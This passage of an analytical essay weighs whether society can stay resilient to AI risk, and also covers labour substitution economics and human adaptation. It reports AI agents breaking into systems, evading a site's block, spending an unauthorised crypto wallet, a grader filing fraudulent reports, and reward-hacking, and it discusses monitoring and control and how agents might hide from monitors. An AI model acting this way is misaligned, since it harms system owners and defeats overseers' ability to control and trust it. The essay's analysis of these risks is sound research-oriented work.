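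*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, written for the Knight Institute, offers computer security as a precedent. Internet worms, which spread from one machine to another, did billions of dollars in damage. Companies responded by paying people to report flaws, testing their software automatically and getting better at repairing it. Governments didn't restrict access to computers. For years, some of the automatic tools had been "superhuman" at finding flaws, and anyone could download them, but they helped defenders more than attackers.

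Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that this was painful. For a time, 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites and search engines. They also concede that the US government has done little to build resilience against AI, which would require many agencies and industries to work together. But they think a ban on spreading dangerous models would be brittle, because models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. Helen Toner makes a similar case in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, although she accepts that misuse could kill thousands or even millions of people.

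These arguments are about misuse. The people who released worms could lose interest or go to prison, and a program that finds flaws has no plans of its own. The precedent is therefore less relevant to the AI-risk argument, in which the AI itself is the adversary.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) addressed that problem in September, after the attack on Hugging Face, in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They want more investment in control, meaning methods such as isolation and monitoring that limit what an agent can do whatever its goals are. They say known control methods would have prevented the attack. They also think the attack supports their "continuity hypothesis", because the agents' bad behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were poor at hiding what they had done.

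The same essay lists what they got wrong. They were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, paid too little attention to dangers that arise before a model's release, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in areas such as hacking. These admissions make them more credible but weaken their case, since resilience depends on companies taking precautions and having time to do so.

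### How small and visible the failures of 2026 were

An early failure teaches people how to avoid a catastrophe only if it meets four conditions:

- It is small enough to leave people able to respond.
- It is visible to those who need to learn from it, and soon enough to help.
- It is correctable, so people can stop the system and remove the cause.
- It is representative, so what people learn from it also works against larger failures later.

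By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). One agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had tried to block it. Another found a cryptocurrency wallet that testers had not given it and used the money to finish a task. These failures were small compared with human extinction.

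Why these failures were small matters more. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), who work for METR, assessed Anthropic's claim that catastrophic risk from its models' misalignment was low in July. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models had limited abilities, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. Their review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal report. If they are right, failures will grow as models become more capable, unless safeguards improve at least as quickly. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) thinks Anthropic was partly lucky to have had no incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face.

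Visibility was worse. The four cases OpenAI disclosed in October had all happened in June, but it didn't know about three of them until August or September. *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* (MacDonald, 2026) recounts how Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki, which the company had not disclosed. OpenAI then began publishing reports under a new disclosure framework, starting with six in mid-September, according to *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026). A resilient system should respond to embarrassment this way, although Reuters had to reveal one of the cases.

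Anthropic's search of its own records shows how hard it is to find such failures, even for a determined company that can search on an enormous scale. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of its models' work and found three cases of a model breaking into someone else's system. In August, staff found a fourth break-in, which had happened seven months earlier, in a set of transcripts the search had missed. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as bad.

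Outsiders see even less. Anthropic let evaluators study internal evidence for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but removed most of what they had found most informative from the published version. The company said it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. If the information would speed up rivals, the redactions may have been good for safety. But AI companies have much stronger reasons to keep what they learn to themselves than the nuclear operators who pooled their lessons after Three Mile Island, because those operators weren't racing one another to build a more powerful reactor.

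### Whether the repairs will last

Forlini reports that OpenAI responded to its failures by blocking models from the live internet during training and testing, strengthening its security and extending its monitoring. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) sorts society's possible responses into avoiding a harmful use of AI, defending against it and remedying the damage. People can do all three after a wiki is hijacked, but a permanent loss of control would leave them unable to correct the failure in any of these ways.

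A lasting fix also depends on identifying the right cause. Many security specialists blame the attack on Hugging Face on missing precautions, while many AI-safety researchers see a failure of alignment. Forlini quotes Yoshua Bengio's explanation that training may have rewarded the agents for cheating. If an automated grader misses a cheat, it rewards the model anyway, and the model becomes more likely to cheat again. In the hospital data case, OpenAI's grader marked some of the agent's answers correct and others incorrect. If Bengio is right, cutting off internet access prevents the break-in but doesn't remove the tendency to cheat. The latest of the 19 cases, from 6 October, involved a grader that tried to upload fraudulent reports about its own findings.

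Claude's four break-ins happened because a testing partner mistakenly connected it to the internet while telling it that it was in a simulation. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote to Congress that such incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. The company later walked the letter back. Engineers who blame the misconfiguration will fix it, but they may not ask why the model kept attacking after it reached the internet.

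The most doubtful condition is that early failures resemble later ones. People mostly learn from the failures they catch, so their lessons come disproportionately from clumsy agents. The model that spent the cryptocurrency wrote in its reasoning that it wasn't sure it had permission. A monitor that reads such reasoning is useful only while agents write it honestly. For this reason, AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claim that control without alignment is enough.

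The continuity hypothesis is a good answer to this if abilities grow gradually, because people would then catch many half-competent attempts at deception before any agent succeeded. But Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges, among other limitations, that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as the models get larger, and that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

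Faster research would also leave less time to learn from each model before the next one arrives. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. The second finding makes it less safe to assume that people will have years between one serious failure and the next, though it isn't evidence of a sudden jump.

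### Observations that would favour each side

The incidents of 2026 fit both views. People who trust society's resilience see small failures, public anger and prompt repairs, while those who doubt it see agents that behaved as expected under the AI-risk argument and companies that took months to notice. Later evidence could favor one view over the other, particularly if people agree beforehand on how to read it.

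Kapoor and Narayanan's case would be stronger if companies discovered incidents within days even as agents became more numerous and capable, or if safeguards built for one generation of models worked on the next without adjustment. Their case would also be stronger if METR or another outside evaluator judged a much more capable model safe because of its safeguards, and not because it was too weak to do much harm.

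Bostrom's case would be stronger if the same kind of misbehaviour kept returning after companies said they had fixed it. A large, unexpected jump in dangerous ability from one model to the next would strengthen it more, as would the chance discovery of an agent that had deliberately hidden its actions from a working monitor for months. Either would directly undermine the continuity hypothesis. Nobody could assess the argument after the final catastrophe, so it is only fair to judge the pessimists by intermediate predictions like these.

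A long period without incidents would be hard to interpret, because agents could have become either safer or better at hiding. Companies could test their monitoring by training some agents to misbehave covertly, without telling the staff who run the monitoring, and counting how many are caught. If monitors caught nearly all of these agents while real incidents became rare, that would be evidence that agents had become safer, as long as the planted agents hid as skilfully as real ones would.

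## Substitution: whether machines can replace the human mind

Even if companies learned to catch every agent that misbehaves, AI that did exactly what its owners wanted could still take over work that only people can do today. Julian Simon expected people to find substitutes for every resource except the human mind. His followers can see AI that works alongside people as similar to a huge increase in population, made up of minds that need electricity instead of food and may have useful ideas. But they can also see AI as a substitute for the human mind if it does people's work at a lower cost.

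Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input to production can replace another. It helps to explain when people would remain indispensable even if machines became abundant, but it can't establish whether AI is dangerous.

### What the elasticity means

A standard formula combines machines and labour into output:

Y = [aM^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r)

Y is output, M is machine work and L is human labour. The weight of machines in production is a, which is between 0 and 1, and r, which is at most 1, determines how well one input can replace the other. The elasticity is 1/(1 − r). If the elasticity is 2, a 1% fall in the price of machine work relative to wages leads companies to use about 2% more machine work for each hour of labour. If it is 0.5, they use only about 0.5% more. So when machines get cheaper, the share of companies' spending that goes to them grows if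 the elasticity is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1.

Suppose that a is 0.5, labour stays at 1, and machine work rises from 1 to 100 because AI has become cheap. Suppose also that the pay for each unit of human or machine work equals what an extra unit of that work adds to output, as it would in a competitive market.

| | Output | Labour's share | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before, with 1 unit of machine work | 1 | 50% | 0.50 |
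| After, at an elasticity of 2 | 30.25 | 9% | 2.75 |
| After, at an elasticity of 0.5 | 1.98 | 99% | 1.96 |

At an elasticity of 2, r is 0.5, so the formula takes the square root of 100, which is 10. Output is (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1)², or 30.25. Labour supplies 0.5 of the 5.5 inside the brackets, or 9%. At an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1, so the 100 becomes 1/100. Output is 1 ÷ (0.005 + 0.5), or 1.98, and labour supplies 0.5 of the 0.505, or 99%. In that case, most of the extra machine work is wasted because there aren't enough people to make use of it.

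Wages rise in both cases, and they rise more when machines are good substitutes. Simon judged scarcity by price, so by his measure people would have become scarcer either way. But wages don't measure how income is divided. At an elasticity of 2, the machine owners' share of all income rises from half to 91%.

In this formula, adding machines never lowers wages, even if machines are perfect substitutes for people. Anyone who predicts falling wages needs a further assumption. Machines might take over tasks that people used to do, which would raise *a*. If *a* rose to 0.99 while machine work rose to 100, then at an elasticity of 2 output would reach 98, but the wage would fall to 0.10, a fifth of its starting level. People and machines might also compete for something in fixed supply, such as land, which would leave less of it for each worker.

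### Comparative advantage

Optimists often reply that people would still have work even if AI were better at everything. The economist David Ricardo made the same argument about trade between countries in 1817. Suppose an AI system can draft 100 contracts or handle 20 customer calls in an hour, while a person can draft one contract or handle two calls. The AI is better at both jobs, but it gives up five contracts for each call it handles, while a person gives up only half a contract. A company therefore gets more done if the AI drafts contracts and people answer the phone.

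This is correct, but it doesn't guarantee anyone a living. The person handles a tenth as many calls as the AI, so nobody would pay the person more than a tenth of what the AI costs. The person can earn at most $5 an hour if the AI costs $50 an hour, and at most ten cents if it costs $1. The argument is reassuring about wages only if AI stays expensive, perhaps because chips and electricity are scarce.

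Horses kept a comparative advantage in something after tractors and lorries arrived, but most cost more to feed than their work was worth. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from more than 20 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960. Unlike horses, people can vote and own property, so they could live on something other than wages, and their future depends on politics and ownership as well as on what they can do.

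### Bottlenecks and weak links

Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti give a stronger reply in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). They treat production as a set of tasks that are all essential. A machine can completely replace a person within any one task, but the tasks are poor substitutes for one another, just as a restaurant can't make up for having no cook by hiring more waiters. If machines did every task but one infinitely well, output would still be limited by how much of the last task people could do. Jones and Tonetti call such tasks weak links.

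They assume an elasticity between tasks of 0.3. Most estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour lie between 0.3 and 0.7, and they argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower. The history of computers supports a low elasticity. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as one in the 1970s, yet the share of US business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. Computing became cheaper faster than companies found uses for more of it, as the formula predicts when the elasticity is below 1.

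In their calculations, even spectacular automation can raise output only modestly. Software accounts for about 2% of GDP, so at an elasticity of 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise GDP by only about 2%. They also consider what would happen if AI did the half of all paid work that people could do remotely at a computer, with infinite productivity. Output rises by less than a fifth at an elasticity of 0.3 and by 50% at 0.5, but it more than triples at 0.75. The result therefore depends heavily on the elasticity, which economists know only roughly. The calculation also assumes that displaced workers stay idle, and output would rise further if they moved to tasks that still needed people.

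The long-run outcome depends on whether machines eventually do every task. If people always had to do 5% of tasks, unlimited machine work on the rest would multiply output by about 3.6 at an elasticity of 0.3. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people improve at their remaining tasks. Labour would receive nearly all income, because machine work would be too plentiful to earn much. If machines could do every task, the owners of capital would receive all the income and growth would explode. So a low elasticity can delay the replacement of people for a long time without preventing it.

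The length of the delay is disputed. If machines keep improving relative to people at the rate typical of American business since 1950, Jones and Tonetti expect income per person in 2060 to be only 13% higher than it would have been at the old growth rate. If the whole economy starts to automate as fast as the computer industry has, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040 and explodes before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. These simulations rely partly on a history of automation that Jones and Tonetti reconstructed by asking ChatGPT, which they call a "heroic measurement".

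*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the gap between economists' forecasts and those of AI companies to how seriously each group takes weak links. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, arguing that automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. That prediction depends on how soon machines can do the remaining tasks, so historical estimates of the elasticity of substitution can't refute it.

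Optimists who rely on weak links for the long run need some essential task that machines can never do or that people won't let them do. Jones and Tonetti's candidates are helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten, but they expect only that these will need people for "at least several decades". A preference for human company might last longer, since people still pay to watch chess grandmasters even though a phone can beat them. But that preference creates jobs only while the people who have it have money to spend.

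### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their future without any AI escaping or plotting against them. People steer economies and governments on purpose when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. But economies and governments also serve people because they need human work. Shops sell coffee to people who have money, and most people have money because somebody needs their labour. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to listen to them. If taxes on AI profits could fund it instead, it would have less reason to listen.

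Each step towards that outcome could be voluntary. A company that insisted on human oversight of every decision would lose business to one that let AI decide faster. Students would stop training for jobs that AI might soon take, which would make employers more willing to use AI. Companies that profited from the change could then spend the money on influencing politicians and public opinion. This differs from the AI-risk argument because it could happen even if every AI system obeyed its owner perfectly. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual systems isn't enough, and that nobody has a plausible concrete plan for stopping the process.

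They describe a milder and a more extreme version of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people remain well off while their share of economic power shrinks, as it does in the formula at an elasticity of 2. Rising incomes could hide the loss. In absolute disempowerment, machines outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many people can't afford necessities. Either could meet Nick Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe if it were permanent, but only absolute disempowerment leads towards extinction.

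Countries that depend on oil revenue give a rough idea of what happens when a state needs less from its citizens. Equatorial Guinea's rulers have grown rich from oil while much of the population has stayed poor. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that good institutions can survive if they are in place before the government becomes less dependent on workers. But even oil states need people as soldiers, officials and nurses, so no country shows what would happen if a government didn't need people at all.

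*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that scenarios like those in *Gradual Disempowerment* assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people are losing influence. This assumption is open to doubt, since people who saw their incomes falling could vote to restrict AI long before the process was complete. But they would have to act while governments still depended on their votes and taxes, and relative disempowerment might feel like prosperity until it was too late.

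### AI research and mathematics in 2026

AI companies have strong reasons to automate their own research, and they now publish figures on their progress. In November 2026, OpenAI estimated how often its agents completed research tasks without human help, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI cautioned that some of the improvement may have come from researchers changing which tasks they gave the agents.

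Researchers still do some of the hardest work themselves. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the agents' output. People still set priorities and decided which results to pursue. The paper also predicted that the tasks hardest to automate would take up more of researchers' time and become the important bottlenecks, which is Jones and Tonetti's argument applied to a single company.

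But some bottlenecks have already gone. Several OpenAI teams used to hold sessions to help researchers fix broken experiments, and one team has stopped because agents do so much of the troubleshooting. Agents may also be starting to supply ideas. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that researchers complained about the agents' judgement and said people had come up with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said OpenAI's coding agent had helped to produce key insights. One researcher had "no confidence" that people's edge in ideas would last.

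Evidence from Anthropic also suggests that the remaining human tasks aren't yet slowing AI research much. METR studied the company for 11 weeks and estimated that it was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace, though the estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the tests. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. AI does best on tasks with clear answers, so the result may not apply to the vaguer parts of research.

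Mathematics has fewer physical bottlenecks than most research because it needs no laboratory and a computer can check a proof. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model. According to The Rundown AI, the release included summaries of the model's reasoning and formal, computer-checkable versions of many proofs.

A new proof is a new idea, so each result that holds up counts against Simon's claim that ideas come only from human minds. But publication doesn't show that every result is right, and a person must check any work that a computer hasn't. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts a day after releasing them because a sign error undermined one argument and work that depended on it. It revised fourteen others the same day. Most fields are also harder for AI than mathematics, because their results can't be checked by logic alone.

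### More code but few more products

The best evidence for weak links comes from programming. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. Developers who used all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, made 180% more commits (recorded changes to a program), but worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases.

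Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose overall, but people's use of new apps didn't. Many of the additional apps may have been poor, or users may take time to find good ones. The data don't distinguish between these explanations, and they leave out software that companies write for their own use.

The comparison between 180% and 30% slightly exaggerates the bottleneck. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity* that agents that work alone can't release software directly, so the study estimated no effect on releases for them. Without those agents, commits rose by 140% and releases by 30%, which is still a large gap. Demirer and colleagues put the elasticity between AI and human effort at 0.25. At that value, adding machines could raise output in the example at the start of this section by at most about 26%.

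The elasticity is low partly because of how companies organise the work. People still review the code, test the product and decide when to publish it. Some of those stages need human judgement, but others may remain human because companies designed their procedures before AI could help. If agents learned to do the later stages well, the elasticity that Demirer and colleagues measured would be out of date. Their study is therefore good evidence that AI hasn't replaced software teams, but much weaker evidence that it can't replace them.

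### What would settle the question

Economic growth figures won't soon settle whether machines can fully replace the human mind. Jones and Tonetti find that if automation continues at its historical pace, growth over the next 75 years speeds up slowly and looks the same whether machines eventually do everything or people keep some tasks forever. A sudden explosion of growth would be evidence for full substitution, but its absence would be consistent with either outcome.

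A more direct test is whether adding a person still improves the result. Companies could give AI systems and mixed teams of people and AI the same budget to carry out a whole project, from choosing the question to delivering a finished product. If the mixed teams kept doing better as AI improved, people would still be contributing something that machines lacked. If people made no difference, or made the results worse, AI would have replaced them in that field. Something like this happened in chess. For some years after a machine defeated the world champion in 1997, teams of people and computers could beat computers alone, but today's programs are so strong that a human partner rarely adds anything.

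The test would need repeating in medicine, building, management and other fields, because Jones and Tonetti's argument requires only one essential task to remain human. It would be especially informative for the work that OpenAI's researchers still do themselves, such as choosing what to investigate. If agents became as good at that as they are at monitoring training runs, few intellectual tasks could still be permanent weak links, and the optimists' case would rest mainly on physical work and on people's preference for dealing with other people.

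### Why full substitution doesn't imply extinction

Being able to do a person's job does not give a machine a reason to kill that person. Full substitution would remove one safeguard against extermination, the need for human labour. For people to die out, somebody or something would also have to take the resources they live on, and people would have to be unable to prevent it. AI systems might take those resources because extra resources help with most goals, but proponents of the AI-risk argument must also show that the systems would have such goals and escape control.

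If people kept ownership of the machines, full substitution could make them very rich. In the example with an elasticity of 2, income from the machines is 27.5 of the 30.25 units of output. Shared equally, that income would leave everyone about 30 times better off than before, whether they worked or not. Pensioners already live on property and political promises instead of current work, because courts and governments protect their claims. Kulveit and colleagues doubt those protections would last if nobody needed the people who rely on them.

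Extinction doesn't require full substitution either. An AI system with a badly chosen goal could release a deadly virus before machines could run the economy, even if its own computers soon stopped working as a result. Jones (2026) warns in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks. When every link is essential, an attacker needs to break only one, and Jones gives the example of someone using AI to hack the financial system or a virology lab.

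## Adaptation: whether people could keep up with AI, merge with it or be succeeded by it

If AI learned to do every task, people could change too, perhaps by using it to think faster or by connecting their brains to it. Some optimists would even be content for AI to take humanity's place. Nobody can yet answer the factual question of whether people can keep pace with AI. Even people who agree on every fact can disagree about what counts as humanity's survival, because that depends on their values.

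### David Deutsch's argument

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist who helped found quantum computing, makes the most ambitious argument that AI could never leave people behind. In Horgan's *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, he defines optimism as the proposition that "all evils are due to a lack of knowledge". People can obtain that knowledge through reason and science, he says, limited only by the laws of physics. If he is right, enough knowledge would let people solve ageing, war and the dangers of AI.

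In Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, recorded in 2022, Deutsch rejects the common fear that a superintelligence would be as far above us as we are above ants. He makes one argument about hardware and another about software. The hardware argument is that the brain is a universal computer, since a person can work through any computation step by step. A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory, so brains differ from other computers only in speed and memory. Deutsch thinks people could add to both. If somebody builds a machine that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.

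In his software argument, Deutsch concludes that people can come to understand anything that anyone can understand. The astronomer Martin Rees suspects that some truths are as far beyond people as quantum mechanics is beyond apes. Deutsch answers that if understanding something required a special piece of brain, an artificial device that sent the same signals could do the same job. On his view, an artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a program with the full range of human creativity, would be our equal in kind.

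The hardware argument is standard computer science, but the software argument is a conjecture. A person with enough paper could carry out every step of a language model's calculations without knowing what the model was writing about, so running a program isn't the same as understanding it. Deutsch told Naval (2024), in *The Deutsch Files III*, that nobody has a theory of what AGI is, and that nobody can prove anything about it without one.

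Patel asked whether the fifth or more of Americans who struggle to add up a bank deposit slip could have created the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch said that nothing in their brains prevents them from learning such things. He said they would have to want to, and might have to absorb a whole culture first, much as some of his relatives learned languages they had never expected to speak when they were forced to emigrate. Patel thought differences between brains were a simpler explanation, and cited the similar IQ scores of identical twins raised apart. Even if Deutsch is right, people who are able to understand something could still be very far from understanding it.

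### A machine that can't be obedient

Deutsch believes that AGIs would be people, with feelings and rights. In Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, from 2023, he argued that a creative machine can't also be obedient. In 1900 nobody could have guessed that the properties of uranium would help supply the world with electricity. A machine forbidden to think about uranium would never have invented nuclear power, and no one can say in advance which thoughts the next problem will need.

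Pinker accepted that such a machine would need unlimited freedom to learn, but not that it would need freedom to choose its goals. He argued that it could search everywhere for a cure without having any other goal. Deutsch replied that a creative system has to decide which lines of research are worth pursuing, and must therefore be able to revise its values. According to Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, Deutsch regards any attempt to shackle an AGI's thinking as slavery. He told Pinker that a slave revolt is the most plausible way for AGI to bring doom.

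Like people who worry about AI risk, Deutsch thinks nobody could keep a fully creative machine under control. He is calmer because he expects such a machine to become a decent citizen if society welcomes and educates it. By his estimate, at most one child in 100 million grows up to be a serious danger to civilisation. But children start out weak, take years to grow up and differ from one another. If an AGI turned out badly, someone could make a million copies of it before anybody noticed.

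According to Audible's *David Deutsch on AGI, Alignment and Existential Risk*, Deutsch thinks AGIs will pose no greater risk than humans. But he considers the risk from humans considerable. In Sana's *David Deutsch*, a podcast from September 2025, he said there is "no upper limit to the size of error we can make", and that every creative society before the Enlightenment destroyed itself by impeding its own ability to solve problems.

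### Deutsch on today's AI

Deutsch doesn't think AGI is close. In the same podcast he said large language models let him write perhaps twice as fast, but he called them almost the opposite of AGI. On 24 September he met Sam Altman of OpenAI at an event described in SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*. Altman asked whether he would be convinced that a future GPT-8 was AGI if it solved quantum gravity, the problem of reconciling quantum theory with Einstein's account of gravity, and could explain why it had chosen that problem and how it had solved it. Deutsch agreed that he would, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*. He thinks the essence of human thought is "choosing motivations", which a system that turns prompts into output doesn't do.

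AI has since solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, reports that in July an AI model settled the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, and that the result had been verified by the next morning. But human mathematicians had posed the problem. The Algorithmic Bridge quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI as saying that his company's Astra model "isn't building new branches of mathematics". By Deutsch's test, then, these systems may still not be general intelligences.

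But Deutsch's test is a poor guide to danger. The agents that attacked Hugging Face didn't need to pass it. A system that was very good at achieving its goals but unable to question them would fail the test, and Nick Bostrom's argument is about that kind of system.

### Solving a problem in time

Deutsch's optimism allows that people may not solve a problem in time. In a passage from his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), reposted as *The Principle of Optimism*, he writes that people fail "always because we did not know enough, in time". Someone who died of blood poisoning in 1935 had a soluble problem, but doctors couldn't yet treat patients with penicillin, which Alexander Fleming had discovered seven years earlier. Likewise, people could lose control of AI because they needed another 30 years to work out how to prevent it.

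In *Optimism, Knowledge, and the Future of Enlightenment* (Deutsch and Rees, 2015), Rees raises a related worry. He is an optimist about technology but a pessimist about politics, because governments can fail to act on what scientists already know. Deutsch could call this a lack of political knowledge, but that only adds another problem for people to solve before the deadline.

Two minds that are equal in kind can also be very unequal in a contest, most obviously if one is faster. Deutsch says that an AGI on fast hardware has no special edge, because people can use fast computers too. But a person who uses a computer still does part of the work in a slow brain. Suppose a machine does 90% of the person's thinking 1,000 times as fast, and the brain does the rest at its usual speed. The person then finishes just under ten times as fast, while a rival that does all its thinking on the machine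 finishes 1,000 times as fast. Deutsch rightly adds, as Pinker does, that experiments can't be hurried, but that would do little to limit the rival's lead in mathematics or hacking.

Another advantage of AIs is that they can be copied. Deutsch said on Sana's podcast that two of him might be useful, but a billion would all want the same job, and people are valuable for their differences. He told Naval that copying wouldn't lead to an explosion of creativity, because two AGIs on one computer would each have half the memory, and an AGI that wanted a second computer would have to buy one.

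This assumes that AGIs would own their hardware and pay their way. AI companies already own vast numbers of chips and can run as many copies as they can afford. Copies can also do different jobs. When an OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, at one point it had 10,000 sub-agents working on different parts and variations of the problem, according to Fortune (2026). Identical copies can also be useful, as a second copy of a good army would be to a general, even if a second Deutsch might add little to a seminar.

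The Neanderthals are a difficult case for Deutsch, because he thinks they had the same creative ability as modern humans, yet they died out. He infers this ability from their tools, which he believes nobody could have made without it. He doubts that competition with modern humans wiped them out, since losers could "retreat to some less favorable place". Instead, he thinks they destroyed their own ability to solve problems. Archaeologists still disagree about why they died out. But even a retreat like the one he describes would count as permanent disempowerment if people never recovered from it.

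Deutsch's argument is a good reason to doubt that AI would think thoughts people could never understand, but a much weaker reason to expect people to understand them soon enough to stay in charge. To keep up, people would need the faster thinking that he says technology can provide.

### Merging with machines

Ray Kurzweil has predicted for decades that people will connect their brains to computers. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he expects AI to reach the human level by 2029. He thinks microscopic devices will connect the upper layers of the brain to computers in the cloud during the 2030s, and that by 2045 people will have multiplied their intelligence a millionfold. On this view, people would not compete with superintelligence because they would become superintelligent themselves.

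If AI could surpass people in the next few years, brain interfaces would have to advance extraordinarily fast to help them keep up. In 2025 a Stanford-led team reported in the journal *Cell* that implants could decode sentences that paralysed people only imagined saying, drawing on a vocabulary of 125,000 words with up to 74% accuracy. That could transform a patient's life, but a healthy person can already speak faster and more accurately. By September 2025 Elon Musk's company Neuralink had implanted its device in 12 people, who use it mainly to control computers and other equipment by thought.

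A faster connection to a computer might not make anyone think faster, because the limit may be the brain's own processing. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated from tasks such as typing and playing video games that human thought and behaviour run at about 10 bits a second, while the senses take in about a billion. They predicted that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about the same rate as it does everything else, 10 bits a second. Kurzweil could answer that he wants to add to the brain's processing as well as its connections, but that is much harder than reading signals from the brain.

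Brain-computer interfaces are attracting investment all the same. In August 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch* (Roytburg, 2025) listed them among Altman's interests, and in January 2026 OpenAI invested in Merge Labs, a start-up he had co-founded to develop them. AI might speed up this research too, but surgeons would still have to test the devices on living people and wait for the results. Genetic enhancement would be slower still, because a child conceived today won't be an adult researcher for more than 20 years. OpenAI thinks it might automate AI research long before then.

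Anyone who relies on enhancement therefore has a reason to want AI slowed down. The limits Altman and Greg Brockman proposed, for example, could rise as people became more capable. Yudkowsky has also recommended making people more intelligent while the world holds off building superintelligence, so that they might then solve alignment.

John Smart, who runs the Acceleration Studies Foundation, thinks people have already begun to merge with AI, without surgery. In an essay in Smart, Vivancos and colleagues' *The Ultimate Team-Up*, he describes a "symbiotic fusion" in which personal AIs learn their owners' values and act on their behalf. He argues that people are domesticating AI as they domesticated animals, by retiring the systems that don't cooperate. He also finds it reassuring that old forms of life persist inside new ones, as single cells do in the human body.

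Neither comparison is as comforting as Smart thinks. Farmers could domesticate cattle because they kept control of which animals bred. And although cells survive in a body, they don't control where it goes, and the body routinely kills those it doesn't need.

Kurzweil's version has a similar problem. If a person's intelligence grew a millionfold and nearly all of it ran on machines, the original brain would supply about a millionth of the whole. The machine part could overrule the brain unless it shared the person's values. Merging would therefore require solving alignment, and the first people to try it would be connecting an unproven system to their own brains. Even if it worked, the result might be so unlike the original person that friends would disagree about whether that person had survived.

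### AI as humanity's heir

Some optimists don't think people need to survive in any form. The roboticist Hans Moravec called intelligent machines our "mind children" in his 1988 book of that name. He expected them to carry on human culture and outgrow us. In *Robot* (1999), he compared people to ageing parents who ought to give their children every advantage and bow out when they can no longer contribute, after a comfortable retirement.

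In a 2023 talk, Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, urged people to prepare for succession by AI instead of resisting it. In a September 2025 podcast interview, he gave four reasons for thinking it inevitable: no single authority runs the world, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent agents will gain resources and power over time. He added that people could choose whether to regard these machines as their offspring and be proud of them.

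The first reason is the weakest, because people can agree on limits without a world government, as they did in treaties on nuclear testing. And even if succession were inevitable, it might still be terrible. The Sun will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, and nobody thinks that outcome is good just because it's inevitable.

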